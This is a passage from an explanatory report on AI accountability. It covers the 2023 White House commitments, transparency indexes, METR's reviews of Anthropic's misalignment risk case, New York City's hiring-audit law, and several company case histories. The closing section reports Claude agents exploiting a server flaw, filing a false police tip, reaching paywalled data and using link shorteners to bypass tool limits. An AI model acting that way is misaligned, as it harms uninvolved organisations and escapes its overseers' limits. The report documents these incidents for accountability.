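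Practice may be worse than these results suggest, because Kallina and colleagues mentioned stakeholder involvement when they recruited participants and so probably attracted people who approve of it. They think law is the best way to get companies to involve stakeholders, because the 28% of practitioners who consulted people to meet legal requirements ranked this among their most important reasons. A law could require companies to explain, at the start of a project, how affected people had helped decide what the system was for.

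### Four barriers, and what practitioners say helps

Ruster groups the obstacles described in the research literature into four barriers: the belief that technology is neutral, the lack of power to act, the division of work into modules, and organisational culture. They often occur together. For example, an engineer who builds one component at a company that rewards only speed may notice that the component could harm people but assume that the buyer will deal with the problem.

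Most technical tools adjust an algorithm or add a step to a team's process. Ruster argues that this approach is too narrow, because the barriers also lie in an organisation's purposes, incentives and rules. The four barriers categorise published findings, so they do not show which obstacle is most common. They also barely cover lack of awareness, which affected both the investigator who could not discuss profiling and the developers who did not know about AI's particular privacy risks.

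Practitioners have fairly consistent ideas about what helps, though few researchers have tested these ideas against a comparison group.

- **A route past the immediate manager.** Rakova and colleagues' interviewees found internal review boards useful, along with clear steps for taking a concern to someone more senior.
- **Published guidance.** Practitioners can use it to persuade managers that a responsible process is necessary, according to research that Kallina and colleagues cite. This is one way in which AI principles help even without penalties.
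- **Expert colleagues.** Among the developers in Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 60% wanted access to guidelines and examples of good practice, and 55% wanted to work with ethicists and lawyers. Continuing education was the least popular option, at 39%.
- **A place in the ordinary schedule.** The start-up held its workshop during a planning meeting that was already taking place, and put the resulting tasks into the same system as its other software work.
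- **Time.** The team that decided against photographing workers could afford repeated fieldwork because it belonged to a research institute, which one member called a "luxury".
- **Experience of more than one profession.** The anti-trafficking interviewees who questioned their field's assumptions had often worked in two, such as computing and fieldwork, or had regular contact with affected people.
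- **Someone to take over.** The workers' screening tool survived a change of institution because a partner organisation accepted responsibility for it. Other tools ended when the staff who ran them left.

A formal mandate can also protect someone who refuses a request. The researcher who used differential privacy worked in a unit responsible for protecting victims and did not share the victims' information with law enforcement. Because protection was the unit's official purpose, the researcher could refuse as part of the job. An engineer who refuses to build a feature usually has no such mandate and may risk losing their job.

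## Checks on whether promises and rules were kept

Interviews and surveys depend on what practitioners choose to report. Researchers can avoid this by looking for evidence of whether an organisation kept a public commitment or met a legal duty. But the evidence usually has to be public, and the organisation often decides what to publish.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, for example, to red-team their models, which means having testers attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run a copy of it. The promises were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues.

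*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House's wording. The team searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the cases where they differed.

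The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. This is only moderate agreement, because two people scoring at random would agree about half the time. They disagreed partly because some promises, such as "advancing privacy", were so vague that almost any company could say it had kept them.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with four indicators (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table below lists some of the easiest and hardest indicators.

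| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Have a program for detecting threats from insiders | 1 |
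| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The best-kept promise was the one about recognising AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%. That figure flatters the companies, because those that made no image or sound models also got the points. Among the eight that did make them, the average was still about 84%, higher than for any other promise. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it describes work out at 17%.)

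Some of the easy promises were already in the companies' interest, since describing what a model can do helps sell it. Giving staff the power to hold up a product is a bigger commitment. Only Google and Inflection published evidence that their trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse, had enough authority or resources. This fits the interviews in which ethics workers said they could rarely order a change.

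A company can keep its promise and still score zero, because the score depends on what it has published. A company with an excellent but secret program for catching employees who try to steal model weights would score 0, while one that published a page about a program that barely works would score 1. Wang and colleagues defend this rule by pointing out that the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. The companies could fairly reply that only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and that describing security measures may help a thief. But at least one company had published evidence for each of the security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

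The scoring could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Some companies could also argue that the promises hardly covered them. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any yet released, and the September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. On a literal reading, neither covered a model the company was already selling. A few signatories mostly do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights meant little for them.

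In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done to keep their promises, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research than on sharing information and reporting to the public. Wang and colleagues' own scores show a similar pattern.

Neither exercise can show that the promises changed companies' behaviour, because a company might have red-teamed its models without promising to. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the promises.

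### Model cards and the transparency index

Model cards allow a simpler check, because anyone can see which sections a developer left blank. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers usually filled in the training section, but they mostly left the evaluation and environmental impact sections empty, and fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything under limitations. Customers could therefore learn how a model was trained, but usually not when it was likely to fail.

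The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards had been empty or sparse, and downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards. If the new cards caused the rise, developers have a commercial reason to fill in their own. Most cards in the study came from small teams and individuals who use Hugging Face, and the data is now several years old, but large companies have similar gaps. OpenAI, which came first in the White House study, still missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

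The Foundation Model Transparency Index is much broader than a model card. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which others build products. The index's 100 indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that went into a company's main model, the model itself, and what happens after its release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition.

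| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | What companies had already published |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies prepared for the index |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies' reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six |

Transparency seems to have improved for a year and then fallen back, but part of this pattern comes from changes in method. In 2024 the researchers invited companies to disclose new information in their reports, and each company did so for about 17 indicators on average. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Mistral prepared a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points.

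The method explains only part of the decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and what effects this has. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or training data that contained the answers.

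IBM scored 95 on the index, the highest score so far, but only 53% in the White House study. OpenAI led the White House study but was in the index's middle group, which averaged 36. The two projects share two authors and a scoring method, so the difference comes mainly from what they measured. A company can be open about how it built a model without showing that it kept its promises on safety.

A company can also score high on the index while behaving badly. One indicator covers disclosure of how much the company pays the people who produce its training data, where they live, and what protections they have. A company could earn the point by disclosing very low wages. A union could then use the figure to argue for better pay, but paying more would not raise the company's score.

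Companies can respond to the researchers before the scores are final, and those that engaged most scored considerably higher, so some of the differences in score reflect how much time a company spent on the exercise. The five companies in the 2025 index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one.

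### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The index and the White House study relied on public information, but a reviewer with access to internal documents can examine whether the evidence supports a company's conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses, among other things, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company rated this risk as low, arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some misalignment had gone unnoticed. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

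Three researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the risk from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

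A model may be safe because it cannot cause a catastrophe, because it has no tendency to, or because someone would stop it. Once a model is capable enough to cause one, only the last two reasons can still hold, and METR found the evidence for both weak. The agreement that risk was low in July therefore gives little reassurance about the next model. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody relying on published documents could have known this.

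Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of the evidence without inspecting the systems. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. Still, under this kind of arrangement, the public sees only the reviews that a company does not block.

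METR had much more access for two assessments it published on 5 November, about AI's role in speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a drawback of better access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since helping competitors move faster could itself increase the risk, but readers must now trust METR's judgement where they might have checked its reasoning. METR could at least disclose that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on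 them.

Outside review can also lead a company to revise its case. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's reviewers did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). By May, METR (2026) had written an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines it described. No law obliged Anthropic to commission the reviews or respond to them, and the company also writes the thresholds it measures its models against.

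### New York City's hiring law

A law can require an organisation to submit to a check. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Vilda Vera Mayuga, who heads the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the City Council that employers may not use such software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year (Mayuga, 2025). An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation and can accumulate daily.

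The law does not require the program to pass the audit. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, although other discrimination law still applies. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability. The hope was that publicity would lead applicants to avoid biased employers, and that employers would then demand fairer programs from vendors.

The rules cover a program only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The law applies, for example, if an employer gives the program's score 50% of the weight, a recruiter's view of the CV 30% and a writing test 20%. If the employer changes the weights to 40%, 40% and 20%, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, and the employer could argue that the law doesn't apply, even if the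 program still marks down the same people. No one outside the company can see the weights. The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that an employer can "sort of unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law does not cover it.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants. They searched in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The team verified what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what it had missed. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

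These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit may use no such program or have decided that its program falls outside the law. It may have hidden the audit deep in its website, be waiting for an auditor, or never have heard of the law. It may also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

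Twenty-six employers replied to the researchers, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using hiring programs for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. This is a change in conduct, possibly one the law's supporters wanted, but someone checking the employer's website could not distinguish it from a violation.

The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring programs on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Wright and colleagues point out that a company's lawyers might advise against publishing an audit because a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. The resulting costs could be much larger than the city's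 maximum fine, which they put at $547,500 a year.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Two of the six authors worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination. The team found more low ratios than Wright and colleagues had. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. The difference between the two results is smaller than it looks, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and counts towards the 53% if just one of them is low. The later collection was also much larger.

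Missing data was a more serious problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a program selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

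s / (a + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

A group's possible selection rate is lowest if all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to it and the program rejected them, and highest if they all belong to it and the program selected them. Suppose a program selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 30 applicants did not give their sex. The women's true rate could be anywhere from 45/130 (35%) to 75/130 (58%). If the men's rate stays at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.15.

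When the researchers did this for the audits that reported the necessary numbers, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%. These results don't show that the programs were biased, but they do show that a published ratio of 0.9 does little to rule out bias.

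Some audits provided little evidence about real applicants. The law allows an auditor to use invented test data if the employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. One auditor created the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so such an audit would probably produce good ratios however the program treats people.

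Employers may also pool data with other employers that use the same program. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for appearing to merge data from different jobs and even different companies. Suppose a program passes 60% of men and 30% of women who apply to be engineers, and 30% of men and 60% of women who apply to be receptionists. If all four groups are the same size, 45% of men and 45% of women pass overall, so the merged ratio is 1, though the ratio for each job is 0.5.

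For programs that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% learns little from this, since half the men and half the women could be above the median while nearly all of the top 5% are men.

None of these examples necessarily breaks the law. Gerchick and colleagues did find some violations, such as audits that omitted the date when the employer first used the program, but the law allows most of the weaknesses they found. Some vendors and auditors nevertheless presented the results as proof of fairness. One auditor stated whether each program had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data on most applicants, and the researchers found no published case in which that auditor had failed a program.

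### Checking the enforcer

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the law. This was unlikely to work well, because an applicant who receives no notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Auditors made test calls about hiring programs to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least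 17 possible violations in the same 32.

The department might have rejected some of these possible violations after investigating. But the Comptroller also found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Most of these problems were visible in public documents, so part of the failure was that nobody with authority had read them carefully. The comparison did not cover employers that published nothing.

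The department accepted most of the recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it promised to send complaints to the right place, train its staff, adopt written procedures, and interview companies or ask for demonstrations of their programs where appropriate. A demonstration could show how much weight an employer gives to a score, which no website shows. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, as do Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper and Timko and Schmidt's firm both sell compliance services to employers, and the latter also conducts these bias audits, so both have a reason to make enforcement sound imminent.

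### Which parts of accountability each check supplies

The table below applies the parts of Bovens's definition of accountability to the four checks.

| | White House promises | Transparency index | METR's October review | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Each company that signed | Developers of major models | Anthropic | The employer, but not the vendor |
| Forum | None appointed; researchers took on the role | Researchers | METR, by agreement with the company | A city department |
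| Duty to explain | For one promise of the eight | None | None in law | Publish an audit summary and notify applicants |
| Judgement | No standard until researchers wrote one | 100 indicators of disclosure | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | Whether an audit exists, but not whether its results are acceptable |
| Consequence | Publicity | A low rank | Publicity, and pressure to revise the report | Fines |

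Of the four, only Local Law 144 has a forum that can impose a penalty, but an employer's duty to explain starts only after it has decided that the law covers it. METR's reviewers could question Anthropic's reasoning in depth, but only because Anthropic agreed. The city department has hardly tried to question employers in this way. The index makes companies easy to compare, but any of them can decline to take part.

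None of the four gives a remedy to someone who has been harmed. A rejected applicant cannot sue under Local Law 144, and the notice the law requires only has to explain how to request an alternative to the program. The employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree.

Better rules could make some of this conduct easier to see. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises define what counts as keeping them, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require a public report, for example six months later. The commitments with dates that AI developers made to the White House in 2026 meet the first condition better than the 2023 promises did. For hiring audits, Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send each audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all on one public website. Employers could then no longer replace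 last year's audit with a new one at the same web address, as some have done.

A public collection would still contain only the audits that employers admit they are required to do. To find the others, the city could require every large employer to declare which programs it uses in hiring and how much weight it gives them, including programs it thinks the law does not cover. Inspectors could then check a sample of the declarations to distinguish employers that had stopped using a program from those that were hiding it.

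## Case histories of principles under pressure

Someone searching an employer's website can see that a bias audit is missing, but not who decided to withhold it. We can sometimes learn who made a decision and why from case histories, because documents leak, injured people sue, and companies under criticism explain themselves. In each of the four cases below, a company already had a principle or internal rule that applied to the decision it faced.

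### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the US military. Dozens resigned the next month. On 7 June, Google responded with a set of AI principles (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). The principles listed four "Applications we will not pursue": weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause "overall harm", and uses that violate international law and human rights (Tiku and De Vynck, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025).

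Some of these limits were clearer than others. If Google had built a missile's guidance system, anyone could have seen that it had broken the pledge on weapons. The pledge on surveillance covered only systems "violating internationally accepted norms", and governments disagree about what those norms are. The pledge against "overall harm" left Google to weigh a product's harms against its benefits. Even Project Maven is hard to classify, because software that finds vehicles in a video injures nobody, but an officer might use its results to choose a target.

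Google did not renew the Maven contract, but this is weak evidence that its AI principles worked, since the employees' protest could explain both the principles and the decision.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole list. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Google could now develop software for a weapon and still follow its principles, as long as it considered the human oversight appropriate. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the new language as vague.

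Google's employees had helped bring about the pledge, but the company could withdraw it without their consent or anyone else's. When it did, it received bad publicity but no penalty.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that the company's AI principles needed updating because the technology had evolved (TRT World, *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare*, 2025). They also argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

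The second argument is stronger. New technology might be a reason to redefine a weapon, but it hardly explains why a company would stop ruling out surveillance that violates international norms. But someone who believes democracies need AI to deter an attack could sincerely conclude that the 2018 pledge was a mistake. The headline of Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) places the change just weeks into Donald Trump's presidency. That timing suggests a political motive but does not establish one.

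Withdrawing a pledge openly is also better than breaking it in secret. The Internet Archive still had a copy of the old list from 30 January 2025, so anyone could compare the two versions and see which applied on a given date. Journalists noticed the change because the old pledge was specific. A company that had only ever promised "appropriate human oversight" would have had nothing to withdraw and would have attracted no such headlines. Google could have made its pledge harder to abandon by writing the limits into its contracts with customers, or by promising a year's notice of any change.

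### Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to children

Meta's stated policy is that young children may not use its platforms. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It was more than 200 pages long (The Decoder, 2025). Under one rule, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Permitted responses included describing an eight-year-old as a "work of art". Global News, citing Reuters' investigation, reported that other rules allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white people".

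Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Ethics workers at other companies often lacked authority over products, but at Meta the rule was approved even with an ethicist taking part. It is unclear whether the ethicist noticed this rule, objected to it or agreed with it. Because three departments shared the approval of such a long document, each might have assumed that another had checked the section on children.

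Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It deleted the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children only after Reuters asked about them. It later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers.

Meta said the rule had been an error. Senator Edward Markey, who had already urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots, found this explanation inadequate. In a letter to Meta, he pointed out that the standards repeatedly used hypothetical examples involving children, although the company supposedly kept children off its platforms. The examples make a drafting mistake unlikely, because someone had to think of the situations, write acceptable replies and submit them for approval. The error may therefore have been a bad decision by several employees, whom Meta's explanation does not identify.

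In August 2025 another senator, Josh Hawley (2025), used his *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* to announce an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chaired. He wanted to know who had approved the rules, how long they had applied, and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He gave the company until 19 September to produce every version of the document. In September the Federal Trade Commission also ordered Meta and several other companies to supply information about how they protect children who use companion chatbots. Meta now faced what Bovens calls forums, which could demand an explanation, but neither demand was a finding that it had broken the law.

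Meta's internal rules were detailed and included examples, as critics who find AI principles too general often recommend, but the rules contradicted the company's public position. Meta had still earned the point for protecting children when researchers scored the White House commitments, because the researchers relied on public documents and could not take its internal standards into account.

A company has some reason to keep such standards private, because people who want to abuse a chatbot can use the exact limits to write requests that stay just inside them. But Meta could have shown the rules in confidence to a regulator or to child protection specialists, who would probably have noticed this rule.

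### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. About 25 others were injured. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's misuse-detection systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June. Staff reviewed her conversations about gun violence and closed the account, but the company did not tell the police until after the shooting.

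OpenAI's rule required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before the company referred a user to the police. This wording appears in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that represents victims. The firm also reports OpenAI's concern that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

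That concern is reasonable, because people discuss violence with chatbots for many reasons, such as writing a novel or describing something they fear. Suppose reviewers examine 100,000 conversations about violence, ten of them from people who will later attack someone. With a low threshold for referral, the reviewers might report eight of the ten, but also 1% of the others. The police would visit about 1,008 people, more than 99% of whom were never going to hurt anyone. With a high threshold, the reviewers might report only 0.05% of the harmless users, but just two of the ten attackers. The police would visit about 52 people, and eight attackers would go unreported.

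A company that promises both privacy and safety has not said what threshold it will use for disclosing what a user tells it. OpenAI's rule did set a threshold, which depended largely on the word "imminent". If a user described a shooting in a way that reviewers found believable but never mentioned a date, the company would not disclose it under a strict reading of the rule.

Closing the account was a poor compromise between the two principles. The user had already lost some privacy because employees had read her conversations, but the police still did not know about them. After the closure, OpenAI could no longer see what she wrote unless it recognised her when she returned. She opened a second account, which the company says it identified only after her name became public.

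People injured in the shooting and relatives of those killed have sued OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported the first case in March, brought by the parents of a girl who was critically wounded. Seven more followed in April and another 30 in September, according to The New York Times (2026). By late November the company faced 38 lawsuits in a US federal court, including one from the government of British Columbia, according to an interview with Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, in CIVICUS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026). The table separates the company's statements from the claims in the lawsuits, which the plaintiffs still have to prove.

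| Question | What OpenAI has said | What plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| How serious did the conversations look in June 2025? | They did not meet the threshold for telling the police | Reviewers saw a credible threat to real people |
| What did reviewers recommend? | It considered alerting the police | They recommended telling the Canadian police |
| Who made the decision? | The company chose not to refer the user | Leaders overruled the reviewers |
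| What about the second account? | The company did not know of it until after the shooting | OpenAI failed to act while the user continued to plan violence on it |
| Was ChatGPT itself at fault? | – | It was a defective product, and the attack was a foreseeable result of its design |

Soon after the attack, the Wall Street Journal reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had urged the company to tell the police, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). Exactly what these employees thought could matter a great deal in court. A complaint quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) alleges that they found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people". That would meet only half of OpenAI's rule, which also required the threat to be imminent. But Courthouse News describes a claim that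 about a dozen employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". If that is true, the company's own reviewers thought the case met the threshold, and its leaders either disagreed or ignored the rule.

The September complaints also allege that the decision belonged to OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and public policy. If the plaintiffs can prove this, the case will mainly be about whether a company let the people who protect its reputation overrule those who assess threats, rather than about a hard choice between privacy and safety. The plaintiffs also cite an incident in which OpenAI locked its offices and told the San Francisco police about a threat to its own staff. Machado accepts that the circumstances differed but thinks the contrast raises doubts about consistency. The comparison is suggestive at most, because a threat against a known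 building may be easier to assess.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter: "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026). The company also revised its threshold for reporting activity to law enforcement, under pressure from the Canadian government. It maintains that the activity did not meet the old threshold, but says it would report it now. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and has promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027.

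The number of referrals is useful, but Machado points out that it does not show how many credible threats OpenAI missed, how many users it wrongly reported, or what happened to them afterwards. OpenAI could also raise the threshold again. Nobody outside the company can review its decisions about individual users, and Canada has no binding law on AI. Machado wants the law to set the threshold and require a human to review each case, with help from trained threat assessors when the evidence is ambiguous. He also wants companies to tell users when they may share a conversation, and to see some form of redress for people who are wrongly reported.

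Such a law would need to deal with privacy and safety together, because different public bodies are now pressing OpenAI about each. The government of British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to pass on what it knew about a user. The province's privacy commissioner is examining how OpenAI handled personal information, and the company is challenging the commissioner's order to produce documents. OpenAI gave the user's conversations to the Canadian police in response to a legal request, but at first refused to share them with the province, which had to sue to get them.

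### Anthropic's agents on other people's websites

Anthropic publishes a description of each new model's behaviour at release, and a risk report every three to six months. It also says it is important to be open about what its models do during testing and internal use. On 9 October 2026, it followed this principle by disclosing some embarrassing findings.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's AI model, Claude, on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

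The best-documented case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam filter, rather than any precaution of Anthropic's, had kept the tip from being forwarded to them and wasting an investigator's time.

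Anthropic had already had trouble finding out what its models had done. In July, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

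The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Software looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The fourth had come to light while Anthropic was preparing evidence for somebody else to examine, which is a point in favour of outside scrutiny. In October, METR's reviewers still had doubts about the company's monitoring.

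Anthropic made all the important decisions. It let test models use live websites, and it decided when to search the transcripts and what to publish. The police department and the other organisations were plainly affected by the tests, but they never agreed to take part and could not object because they did not know about them.

After the discoveries, Anthropic notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and began to modify its training. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension is to last until the company is confident it can control its agents, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on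 US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

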